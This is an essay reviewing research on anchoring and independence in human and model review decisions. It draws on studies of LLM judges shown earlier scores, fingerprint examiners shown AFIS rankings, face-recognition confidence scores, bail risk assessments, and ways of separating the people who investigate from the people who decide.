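This would also make criteria drift easier to handle. If the reviewer thinks of a fourth fact after reading 50 replies, she can add it and have the model recheck them all. But a list of facts won't capture everything that makes an answer good. A reply could include all three facts and still be rude, or put the deadline where few customers would see it. Dietz and colleagues are also working on ways to help people write the lists. If that help includes the model's own suggestions, people may anchor on them and fail to notice what is missing. The proposal responds to known problems, but the essay doesn't test it against the alternatives, so it is not a proven solution.

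### Using another model as the checker

A company that can't afford enough reviewers might have a second model check the first one's ratings. But an earlier rating can influence a model too, much as a physician's diagnosis did. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt said that the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, which was really a random number below 4.

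Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when given this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points, and the share it passed fell by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. Newer models have replaced most of these and may respond differently.

This may not have been anchoring in the strict sense. In a closer look at one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave about the same score whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so its anchoring index was near zero. Being told that the text had failed before may have mattered more than the number. But on a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's own score by about 0.27 points. Kapetanovic and colleagues used only failing scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high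 earlier score would raise a model's rating.

The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on messages from a system that checks whether marketing campaigns follow the rules. An older model had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these when it judged them without seeing the wrong label, but only 25 when the prompt included it. The older model had labelled another 219 messages correctly. On these, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76 to 68 per cent when it was shown a wrong label.

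Telling the model to ignore earlier ratings prevented that loss of accuracy on the marketing messages. But it didn't reduce the fall in the summary's scores, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the fall larger. The most direct solution is to leave earlier ratings out of the prompt.

Other information in the prompt can also affect a model's output. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes research in which the relevance of earlier documents in a batch affected models' ratings of later ones. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) found that arbitrary numbers tended to shift the answers of six small, older models to questions like those in the 1974 wheel-of-fortune experiment.

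A second model may repeat the first one's mistakes even without seeing its ratings. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini, compared with 0.41 between either model's errors and those of unaided people. If someone always picked the right answer when at least one of two sources had it, combining Sonnet with Gemini would give 74.9 per cent accuracy. Combining either model with people who hadn't seen its answers would give 78 to 79 per cent.

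## Fingerprint examiners and the manager who controls what they see

Fingerprint examiners were checking machine suggestions long before language models existed. Some laboratories also control what each examiner sees and in what order, so they have practical experience with role separation.

### From a crime scene to a ranked list

Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, describe a typical fingerprint search. An examiner first decides whether a print from a crime scene is clear enough to use. The examiner or the software then marks the points where ridges in the skin end or split. The software compares these points with those of the prints in a police database, which often holds millions, and returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity, usually with a score for each. The examiner normally compares the top 10 to 20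 with the crime-scene print and decides whether any of them came from the same finger.

Searching a large database also turns up look-alikes. Suppose one finger in a million resembles a particular crime-scene print closely enough to mislead an examiner. An innocent suspect with ten fingers has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of having such a finger. A database of ten million people would contain about 100 such fingers, and the software would put the closest near the top of the list. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked a print from the Madrid train bombings to an innocent American, Brandon Mayfield. Gibb and Riemen report that a review attributed the error to both confirmation bias and the unusual similarity of the prints.

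### Moving the matching print

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether a candidate's place on the list affects examiners. A journal published the main experiment in 2012. They sent lists to 23 working examiners through the software the examiners used for casework, without telling them about the study. The lists covered 160 crime-scene prints of medium or low quality, with 10 or 20 candidates for each. Some lists didn't include the matching print. On the others, the researchers put it first, near the top, near the bottom or last. Examiners had to judge every candidate, which produced 55,200 comparisons, 1,832 of them with the matching print.

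Examiners missed 27.4 per cent of the matches, either by excluding the print or by calling the comparison inconclusive. They missed 26 per cent when the matching print was first or last, 28 per cent when it was near the top and 31 per cent when it was near the bottom. These differences were not statistically significant, but examiners spent significantly longer on the matching print when it was first.

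Position seemed to matter more when examiners worked quickly. Quick comparisons were more likely to end in a miss, and this link was about half as strong when the matching print was first. Dror and Wertheim conclude that a hurried examiner is more likely to miss a match lower on the list. This is plausible, but examiners chose how long to spend on each print, and its position influenced that choice. They may have been quick with the first candidate because the match was obvious and with the eighth because they had stopped expecting one.

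Examiners also declared 49 false matches, mostly with the first or second candidate. The researchers then excluded lists with more than one declared match, which probably resulted from slips with the mouse. Only 12 false matches remained, also concentrated near the top. However, the researchers had moved only the matching print, so the other candidates near the top were probably the closest look-alikes. Dror and Wertheim reply that some false matches occurred even when the true match was further down the same list. That doesn't settle whether position or resemblance caused the errors, because an examiner can miss a smudged true match and also be misled by a look-alike.

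In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled some of the lists, and false matches were still concentrated near the top, though there were only 31. In a third, position on its own had no significant effect on misses or comparison time. Rank probably influences examiners, but less consistently than the first experiment suggests.

### Why rank works like an estimate

A candidate's rank on the list reflects the software's similarity score, so an examiner who sees the rank sees an estimate even if the screen shows no score. The rank is also informative. Gibb and Riemen discuss an algorithm that puts the match first in 95 per cent of the lists that contain one. If half of all ten-candidate lists contain a match, the first candidate has a 47.5 per cent chance of being the match, and each of the others has about a 0.3 per cent chance.

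An examiner who knows this can reasonably expect little from the ninth candidate. But if she only skims it, she may miss a match that the software ranked too low, and catching those matches is where a careful human can add most. She faces the opposite risk at the top of the list, where the ranking may make her more willing to declare a match. If it does, a court may treat her conclusion as independent confirmation of the software's result when she has partly repeated it.

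### Releasing information in a fixed order

*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) proposes a procedure called *linear sequential unmasking*. The examiner first studies the crime-scene print by itself and records the features she can see and how confident she is in her analysis. She sees the reference print, a clear print from a known person, only after she has recorded these. She may revise her first analysis, but the procedure limits the changes she can make and requires her to document them.

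The order matters because the reference print is usually much clearer. An examiner who sees it first may look for its features in a smudged crime-scene print and find some that aren't there. Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim found in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability* that examiners were more likely to call a crime-scene print suitable for comparison when they saw it beside a reference print from a different person than when they saw it alone. According to *Biased and Biasing* (2025), the FBI put more emphasis on working in this order partly because the Mayfield review had criticised circular reasoning.

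A later version of the procedure covers other kinds of evidence. People start with the evidence that is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them, so a detective would watch camera footage before reading witness statements. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet for applying the procedure to real cases.

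The procedure resembles asking a peer reviewer for a score before she sees a machine report, but it protects less against anchoring. The examiner can record only what she sees in the crime-scene print, because she has nothing to compare it with yet. She reaches her verdict after seeing the list, so any ranks and scores it shows can still influence her.

### The case manager

Case files contain some information that fingerprint examiners don't need. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes a 2006 experiment in which examiners changed 17 per cent of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. One remedy is to have a case manager read the file and pass on only what the examiner needs, such as the surface the print came from and the method used to make it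 visible.

In this arrangement, the case manager investigates and the examiner decides. The database software also does part of the investigating, because it chooses the candidate prints. If a laboratory controls what the manager passes on but still shows the examiner the software's scores, it has separated her from only one of the two investigators.

Gibb and Riemen describe how the Dutch national police divide the work. One examiner who knows the case decides how much effort each print deserves. After an assault in a flat, for example, a bloody print in the hallway outside would get more attention than a print on the inside of the door. Comparing ridges doesn't require this context, so the examiners who do the comparisons see little more than a case number and don't work on cases from their own region.

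If an examiner finds a likely match, two others analyse the crime-scene print separately before they see the reference print. If they disagree, the police can ask three more examiners to work separately and then discuss the case. If these three can't agree, the most cautious opinion stands. A difficult print can involve eight examiners in all.

Even in this system, the people who check the match receive a single reference print, so they can infer that a colleague has already picked it. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes a possible solution, an "evidence line-up" in which the examiner has to find the right reference print among several wrong ones. In 2023, the Dutch candidate lists still showed the software's scores, although the police were considering hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates.

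### Do these measures reduce errors?

The evidence that context and order affect examiners' judgements is better than the evidence that these remedies reduce mistakes. A reduction is hard to detect partly because false matches are rare. Gibb and Riemen cite an FBI study in which examiners made false matches 0.1 per cent of the time and missed true ones 7.5 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that a remedy halves a false-match rate of 0.1 per cent, researchers would need about 47,000 comparisons with the remedy and as many without it.

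Blind testing can at least measure how often a laboratory makes mistakes. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center tests its staff with invented cases. For fingerprints, a separate quality team registers volunteers in the local database under false names and uses their prints. Across all the laboratory's departments, analysts recognised only 51 of 901 completed cases as tests. They recognised some of these because the handwriting on the forms looked too neat to be a police officer's.

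Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021), in *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing*, analysed 376 fingerprints from 144 of these cases. Examiners made no false matches, but they searched the database for only about 346 of the prints, so the actual false-match rate could still be as high as 0.9 per cent.

Most of the matches were missed because the software didn't list the right person as a candidate. *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025), a summary from the forensic statistics centre CSAFE, says that examiners found no match for 41 per cent of the prints, or about 150, even though the right person was in the database. The right person was on the software's list in only two of these cases, so hiding ranks or case details couldn't have helped in the others.

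Two misses is also far fewer than Dror and Wertheim's experiment suggests. Their examiners wrongly excluded about 15 per cent of the matching prints, compared with 1 or 2 per cent in Houston. This may be because Dror and Wertheim put the matching print on the list whether or not the software would have found it. In a real search, the list includes only matches the software found, and those are probably easier for people to recognise too.

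The Houston results don't show whether unmasking or a case manager improves accuracy, because there was no comparison group. The laboratory could find out more by showing scores in a random half of its test cases and hiding them in the other half. Misses would be easier to study this way than false matches, because misses are more common.

Evidence on having a second examiner check the first one's work is also limited. Gardner, Kelley and Pan, in *Latent Print Proficiency Testing*, found that verification did little to reduce errors in tests that examiners knew were tests. Checking may work better if the second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion. When Houston's firearms examiners worked this way, they reached different conclusions in eight of 40 cases and resolved all eight by discussion. This shows that blind checks can expose disagreement, but not that the final conclusions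 were more accurate.

### Useful context and the cost of hiding it

Critics of these measures argue that context can make examiners more accurate, because a doubtful match is more likely to be correct if the suspect has confessed. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by William Thompson, who modelled how forensic decisions affect convictions. He found that if irrelevant information leads examiners to declare matches on weaker evidence, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly.

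Stewart and Kukucka add that a court may count the same evidence twice. Suppose other evidence puts the odds at 4 to 1 that the suspect left the print, and the court thinks a reported match multiplies those odds by 100, to 400 to 1. If the examiner knew about the other evidence and declared a match more readily because of it, her report might justify multiplying the odds by only ten, to 40 to 1. This is a good reason to withhold a confession from her, since the court will hear about it anyway.

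This is a weaker reason to hide the software's ranking, because the ranking is evidence about the print itself and, if the examiner doesn't see it, perhaps no one will. Dror and Wertheim say that laboratories need to know whether the ranking helps examiners before removing it. In their second experiment, examiners missed more matches when the lists were shuffled, roughly 28 per cent against 21, assuming the two kinds of list were equally common. But shuffling also gave the matching prints lower scores on average, so the displayed scores may have misled the examiners. A laboratory could avoid this problem by hiding the scores. There was no such difference in missed matches in the third experiment.

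As with physicians and peer reviewers, a compromise is to show examiners the ranks and scores only after they have recorded a decision, and to keep that first decision on file.

Separation also takes staff and time. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a blind testing programme needs at least two full-time employees. Materials can be cheap, though. In 2018 Houston spent $20 on supplies for its own blind fingerprint tests and $6,060 on tests it bought in. Unmasking may need no extra staff if the software withholds the reference print until the examiner has finished her first analysis, as the Dutch system does. The Dutch police also limit the extra work by asking whether a disputed print still matters before they call in three more examiners. Often it doesn't, because they have already identified the same person from other prints.

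Staff may come to accept blind testing. Gardner and Neuman (2023), in *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners*, surveyed 338 examiners and found that those whose laboratories used blind testing viewed it more favourably than the others did. But laboratories with willing staff may have been more likely to introduce it.

### Confidence scores on faces

Police face-recognition systems also return lists of candidates, often with a confidence score for each. Stewart and Kukucka tested the effect of these scores on 149 US adults, who compared a robber's face from a surveillance camera with the faces of three candidates, all presumably innocent. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84.

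On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave the candidate with the highest score (98) an average similarity rating of 4.2, compared with 3.6 for the middle candidate and 3.2 for the lowest (84). But the candidates always appeared in order from highest score to lowest, so the order may explain some or all of the difference.

The scores had no detectable effect on whom people identified. Of the 110 who picked someone, 34.5 per cent chose the candidate with a score of 98 and 33.6 per cent chose the one with a score of 84. With so few people, the true share choosing the top score could be from about 26 to 43 per cent, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The larger problem was that 74 per cent of participants identified an innocent man.

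Biographical details had a clearer effect. In a second task, the researchers assigned these details to the candidates at random, and 51 per cent of participants who picked someone chose the candidate with a record of similar crimes. A story may be more persuasive than a number, but the first task also used faces of White men and the second used faces of Black men. Most participants were White, and Stewart and Kukucka note that people find it harder to identify faces of another race, which may have made participants rely more on the details.

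The participants were not professionals, but many police users aren't trained in face comparison either. Stewart and Kukucka cite a report that only 5 per cent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. They recommend hiding scores, randomising the order and adding to the list people who can't be guilty, such as someone who had died before the crime. If an examiner picked one of them, the police would know she had made a mistake.

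Because every candidate was innocent, the experiment couldn't show whether accurate scores help. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) included both right and wrong answers. Its 195 participants watched short videos of people in a corridor, then decided whether a face belonged to the person they had seen. When the face did match, being told so made them more accurate, more confident and faster. People who were better at recognising faces were no less influenced. Curley and colleagues also cite an experiment in which verdicts presented as an algorithm's influenced people who had been told to ignore them.

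### The EU's two-person rule

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, when an AI system identifies someone remotely, for example from camera footage, its user will not be allowed to act on the result until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities, so it may not apply to many of the searches described here.

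The rule does not apply yet. It is one of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which an amendment postponed in July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Those duties will apply to biometric identification from 2 December 2027.

How much the second person adds depends on what both of them see. Suppose each would wrongly confirm an innocent candidate 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will do so 4 per cent of the time. If seeing the same confidence score gives their errors a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 12 per cent. The Act requires separate verification, but it doesn't explicitly require anyone to hide the score.

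Article 14 also requires providers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing those systems "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this duty falls on the provider, although the bias also depends on how the organisation using the system arranges the work. A provider could meet the duty with an on-screen warning, while a police force that uses the system decides whether its two checkers see the score or each other's answers.

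## Judges shown a risk score, and judges who ruled earlier in the same case

Like fingerprint examiners, some judges see a machine's estimate before they reach a conclusion. Courts have also long divided cases between people who investigate and people who decide, and psychologists have tested whether this makes decisions fairer.

### A bail trial in Wisconsin

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a court decides whether to release the person on a "signature bond", which requires no payment, or to demand cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied the effect of giving the judge a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA is a simple scoring formula, not a language model. It uses a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risks that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A second formula turns these scores into a recommendation.

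The researchers randomly chose which hearings would include the recommendation. Their analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, and all the hearings were before the same judge. The judge followed the recommendation slightly more often after seeing it, but demanded cash bail about as often overall. These percentages come from the researchers' counts:

| PSA's recommendation | Judge demanded cash bail without seeing it | Judge demanded cash bail after seeing it |
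|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge disagree with it about a fifth less often. At MIT Solve, seeing only GPT-4's verdict made screeners disagree with it about two-fifths less often. The judge may have used the PSA mainly to settle doubtful cases. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing in which the prosecution asked for $300 in bail and the defence asked for a signature bond. The official in charge called it "a close call" and followed the PSA.

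The trial can't show that the judge was responding only to the number, because the lawyers saw the recommendation too. The recommendation may have influenced the judge partly through what the lawyers asked for.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

To find out whether the recommendation improved decisions, the researchers needed to know which decisions were mistakes. For example, they counted a signature bond as a mistake if the person went on to commit a crime, and cash bail as a mistake if the person would not have committed a crime on a signature bond. But nobody can observe what someone given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the "selective labels" problem.

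Random assignment makes it possible to measure how a recommendation changes the number of mistakes a judge makes, even though the total is unknown. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and the same unknown number in each, *N*, would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The judge grants 750 signature bonds in each group. Of those 750 people, 580 stay out of trouble without the recommendation and 600 with it. The number of people who faced cash bail needlessly is *N* − 580 in the first group and *N* − 600 in the second, so it falls by 20 whatever *N* is. Mistaken signature bonds also fall by 20, from 170 to 150, so the judge makes 40 fewer mistakes with the recommendation.

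In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate. In their 2026 review *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the trial as reasonably powered, but it was probably too small to show whether the recommendation changed the error rate. If seeing the recommendation never pushed the judge away from it, the 5.6-point rise in agreement means it changed about 5.6 per cent of decisions. Even if every change had corrected a mistake, the error rate would have fallen by only 5.6 points. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the margin of error was about 7 points either way, or somewhat less after adjusting for differences between the people arrested. The trial therefore shows that the recommendation had a limited influence on this judge, but gives little evidence of whether that influence was good.

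### The algorithm without the judge

Comparing the judge with the algorithm alone is harder, because the algorithm never decided bail on its own. In 357 cases, the judge granted a signature bond against the PSA's recommendation, and the researchers could see what those defendants did next. In 159 cases, the judge demanded bail although the PSA recommended a signature bond, so the researchers could not see what those defendants would have done on a signature bond. They therefore calculated a range for the difference between the algorithm's error rate and the judge's.

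The algorithm was harsher than the judge, and following it would have led to needless bail more often. Whether it was worse overall depends on how bad a needless demand for bail is compared with a mistaken signature bond. For new crimes of any kind, the data clearly favoured the judge only if the needless demand counts as at least 1.78 times as bad. For new violent crimes, the threshold is 0.35 in an earlier version of the paper. Below these thresholds the comparison was inconclusive. The language model Llama 3, given the same facts as the PSA, was also harsher than the judge, but much stronger models have since replaced it.

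Another algorithm might do better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. The judges in those data released people with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48 per cent.

### The trial's final report

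The 1,891 cases were only about 40 per cent of those in the trial. The summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), again reports a modest effect on decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45 per cent received signature bonds when the court saw the PSA, compared with 58 per cent when it did not. But 28 per cent of all defendants committed a new crime with the PSA and 27 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Missed court dates and days in jail did not change significantly either.

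Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The PSA did not predict risk well in Dane County, and the bail decision may have made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of people would offend or miss court on one type of release but not on another. If the PSA changed 5.6 per cent of decisions, and those decisions were no more likely than others to involve such people, it affected behaviour in about three cases in a thousand. A recommendation could therefore improve a judge's predictions without reducing crime.

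Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider research that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, who often override them. They see no sign of overreliance, and in one study the recommendations influenced judges less over time. But overriding a score doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. In a study of 62 judges by Victoria Angelova and colleagues, some judges improved on the algorithm's recommendations, and these judges were less likely than the others to release people facing violent charges. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which predicted misconduct poorly.

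Judges may defer more to other people in the courtroom than to a risk score. The same review cites a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail, but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A judge's own earlier decision in the case can also influence her.

### The judge who ordered detention

Sometimes the judge who decides whether to detain a suspect before trial later decides whether the suspect is guilty. *'Guilty, no doubt'* (Lidén, Gräns and Juslin, 2019) tested whether the first decision affects the second. Sixty-four Swedish judges were given eight scenarios. In some, they decided whether to detain the defendant themselves, and in others they learned what a colleague had decided. They then rated the defendant's trustworthiness and the strength of the evidence, and gave a verdict.

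Judges who had ordered detention themselves rated the evidence of guilt as stronger, and were more likely to convict, than judges whose colleague had ordered it. Both groups knew that the defendant was in detention, so that can't explain the difference. The experiment is therefore a fairly direct test of having a different person make the later decision, whereas a laboratory's case manager changes what the examiner knows.

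One weakness of comparing judges who ordered detention with judges told that a colleague ordered it is that the first group may already have found the evidence stronger. Suppose 60 of 100 judges find the evidence in a scenario strong and would convict 80 per cent of the time, while the other 40 find it weak and would convict 30 per cent of the time. If all 100 decide on detention themselves, only the first 60 order it, and 80 per cent of those 60 convict. If all 100 are instead told that a colleague ordered detention, 60 per cent convict. The 20-point gap appears even though making the decision changed nobody's mind. Comparing everyone who made the detention decision, whichever way they ruled, with everyone who was told of one would avoid this problem, provided that both groups had the same share of detained defendants.

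Changing the judge may not remove all the influence of the first decision either. Judges considered detained defendants less trustworthy overall. If a colleague's decision to detain them contributed to this, a court would have to hide the detention order as well as change the judge. That is hardly possible when the defendant arrives from jail.

Lidén and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy on 80 law students. Half rated each piece of evidence separately before rating the evidence as a whole, and the others gave only the overall rating. Students who took the extra step thought the evidence as a whole was weaker, but the step didn't change their verdicts. The researchers conclude that changing who decides is more promising. This seems reasonable, although they tested that remedy on judges and the extra rating step on students.

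### Evidence from two opposed sides

A judge new to the case still depends on whoever gathered the evidence. In the adversarial system used in the United States and England, each side finds and presents its own evidence, while in the inquisitorial system common in continental Europe, the court takes charge of the questioning. Supporters of the adversarial system argue that each side has a strong reason to find facts the other would rather leave out, and that hearing both sides stops a judge from settling too early on a first impression.

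In 1972, the psychologists John Thibaut and Allan Lind and the lawyer Laurens Walker led some participants to expect a guilty verdict before showing them a case. This expectation had less influence when two opposing lawyers presented the evidence than when one neutral lawyer presented both sides. The result supports the idea that a committed opponent can make a decision-maker take the other side seriously.

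The experiment is weaker evidence against real inquisitorial courts. In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, an article prompted by the experiment, Damaska explains that an inquisitorial judge questions witnesses directly and tries to reconstruct the whole story, which someone who only listens to a neutral lawyer can't do. Damaska also notes that researchers can hardly study the accuracy of real trials, because they rarely have an independent record of what happened. Simulated trials solve this problem, but they are artificial.

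In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, the same team (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) then studied the lawyers. They had 104 law students act as lawyers in the case of a man who had stabbed a friend with a piece of glass after the friend knocked him down. Half were partisans, who expected to earn more if their client won. The researchers told the others to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The students spent points to buy facts about the case, then chose which facts to pass on. The researchers set the share of favourable facts each student found at 25, 50 or 75 per cent.

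Partisans with a weak case searched hardest. When only 25 per cent of the facts favoured their client, they bought 26 facts on average, while neutral students bought about 20. The two groups did not differ significantly when the facts were balanced or favourable. This supports the claim that partisans investigate thoroughly, at least when their case is weak.

Partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their client. On an index where 0 means passing on the same mix of facts as they found and 1 means passing on only favourable ones, partisans averaged between 0.81 and 0.97, while neutral students averaged between 0.01 and 0.15. Partisans held back slightly less when they faced another partisan, perhaps because they expected their opponent to reveal the damaging facts.

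Together, these habits can make a one-sided case look more balanced than it is. When both sides had partisan students, a student with 25 per cent favourable facts bought 27.5 facts on average, of which about 6.9 would help the client. A student with 75 per cent favourable facts bought 17, of which about 12.8 would help. If each passed on only the helpful facts, 35 per cent of the facts the judge heard would favour the weaker side, instead of the true 25 per cent. Part of this shift comes from the stronger side buying fewer facts, which could be chance. If that student had bought 22.5 facts, like a neutral student in the same position, the weaker side's share would be 29 per cent.

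An economic model gives a similar result. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) assume that each side offers the court its own interpretation of the evidence. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but gains that side more if it does. If the court can't tell perfectly which interpretation is more likely, its decisions favour the side with the more extreme and less likely one.

Even so, two partisans give the judge a much better sample than one. If only the student with the weak case had reported, nearly everything the judge heard would have favoured the weaker side. Two neutral investigators would give the most representative sample, if they stayed neutral and searched hard enough.

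### Coming to believe in an assigned side

Investigators who intend to be fair may still lean towards the side they work for. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2014) assigned people to act as prosecutor or defence counsel, then asked them to predict the court's ruling. The participants' predictions favoured the side they had been given, although they had stopped playing the role and could earn a substantial sum for accuracy. This suggests that they believed their own case and weren't just arguing for it.

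Spamann (2024) found the bias in law students who had spent 40 minutes or less acting as advocates, and a simple intervention didn't remove it. Spamann also cites a 2012 study that found it at the end of a moot court competition, after students had typically worked on the case for over 30 hours. Practice at arguing legal cases therefore doesn't seem to remove the bias, though most of this evidence comes from students.

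Professionals whose job is to be impartial can still be biased. UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom* describes an experiment in which forensic psychologists and psychiatrists assessed sexually violent offenders. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous than did those who believed they were working for the defence.

Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2019), in *From devil's advocate to crime fighter*, found that prosecutors assessed cases in a fairly balanced way before and while deciding whether to press charges, but looked more for confirmation of guilt once they had charged someone. Committing to a decision may therefore affect judgment more than job title does. If so, a case could pass to someone new after the decision to charge, and the first investigator's work up to then might still be reasonably fair.

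These findings are a good reason not to let an advocate give the verdict, but they don't show that separating the roles makes verdicts more accurate. The decider still has to work from what the advocates report, and although she can allow for an investigator's bias if she knows which side the investigator was on, she can't correct for facts that nobody passed on. The experiments on assigned roles mostly measured the advocates' predictions, so they don't show how much of the bias would remain in a judge who had heard both sides.

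### Separate staff in government agencies

Many government agencies both investigate people and rule on their cases. In formal hearings under the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, staff who investigate or prosecute a case generally may not help decide it, advise on the decision, or supervise the official who conducts the hearing. But agency heads are exempt, so they can approve an investigation and later rule on the result. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that combining investigation and adjudication doesn't by itself make a hearing unconstitutional.

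The main objection to a strict separation is that the investigators may understand the case best. An official deciding whether a bank broke a complicated rule may need help from the accountants who examined its books. Damaska describes the same difficulty in trials. An inquisitorial judge receives a file summarising what the witnesses know, because she couldn't question them effectively without it. A judge in an adversarial trial starts without that knowledge and finds it hard to ask useful questions. But the file could also give the inquisitorial judge a theory of the case before she hears any testimony.

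The Administrative Procedure Act partly addresses this problem by letting investigators appear in the public proceedings as witnesses or lawyers. The official can then draw on the accountants' knowledge, and the bank can hear what they say and challenge it. This limits private influence on the decision, though it can't help if the accountants overlooked something and the bank has no reason to mention it.

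## Letting a model investigate and a person decide

A funder that wants both a model's help and a reviewer's own judgement could have the model investigate, as an agency's investigators do, and leave the score to the reviewer. How independent that score is depends on what the reviewer sees and when.

| Arrangement | What the decider sees | How the model can still influence her |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | The evidence the model gathered | Its choice of evidence |
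| Evidence and verdict | Both, before she scores | Its choice of evidence and its verdict |
| Delayed verdict | The evidence, then the verdict once she has recorded a score | Its choice of evidence, and any revision she makes |
| Human briefing | A brief from a colleague who used the model | The colleague's opinion and choice of evidence |

No experiment seems to have compared all four on the same cases, and human briefing has had almost no testing at all.

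### Evidence only

In 2023 Tim Miller proposed that decision aids should show the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending an answer. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested this idea with 375 people in Germany. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people, such as their age and whether they had a degree, and estimated the probability that each earned more than the median. Kornowicz measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the person earned more than the median, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25.

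People averaged 0.200 without help, 0.185 with evidence only, 0.173 with only a recommendation and 0.201 with both. In the condition closest to Miller's proposal, where people had to click to see the evidence, they averaged 0.230. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. By a rough calculation, the 95 per cent interval for the effect of evidence only, compared with no help, runs from an improvement of 0.05 to a loss of 0.02. Copying the AI exactly would have improved on the unaided score by only about 0.02.

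The evidence also showed how far each fact had pushed the AI's estimate up or down, so a participant who compared the two sides could probably guess what the AI would have recommended. But of those who had to click to see the evidence, only 63 per cent opened both sides for all four people.

Kornowicz describes an earlier experiment by Le and colleagues in which evidence without a recommendation did improve decisions. Later tests have also disagreed with each other. Jain and colleagues found that evidence alone helped fact-checkers when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Benk and Miller asked people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than the others, and they took 49 seconds per decision, compared with 29 for people who saw only a recommendation.

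Benk and Miller argue that evidence alone has a different advantage, because it left people's threshold for saying "yes" about where it was without AI, while recommendations lowered it. Recommendations with explanations clearly lowered the threshold more than evidence alone did, by 0.34 compared with 0.09 on the study's scale. Bare recommendations lowered it by 0.19, but each figure has a standard error of 0.06, so their effect may not really differ from that of evidence alone. A lower threshold also isn't necessarily worse, because unaided participants were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and the recommendations may have made them more balanced.

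Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested two evidence displays on 35 clinicians who treat severe injuries. The clinicians watched short simulated cases and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Compared with no help, a display that summarised the patient's information raised the odds of a correct decision by 26 per cent, which was not statistically significant. A display that added a recommendation, which was right three-quarters of the time, raised the odds by 80 per cent, a significant increase. The difference between the two displays was not significant.

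The recommendation probably isn't the only reason for that 80 per cent. It appeared only at the end of each case, and in about a third of the decisions clinicians had already moved on. Final answers given before the end were right 64 per cent of the time in this condition and 55 per cent with the summary alone, even though the displays were the same until then. Some of that gap arises because wrong answers that clinicians corrected after seeing the recommendation are excluded from the early answers, but clinicians made only 16 such corrections.

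### A one-sided selection of true facts

One surgical resident in that experiment worried that a summary could put "emphasis on the wrong piece of information", which hiding the verdict does not prevent.

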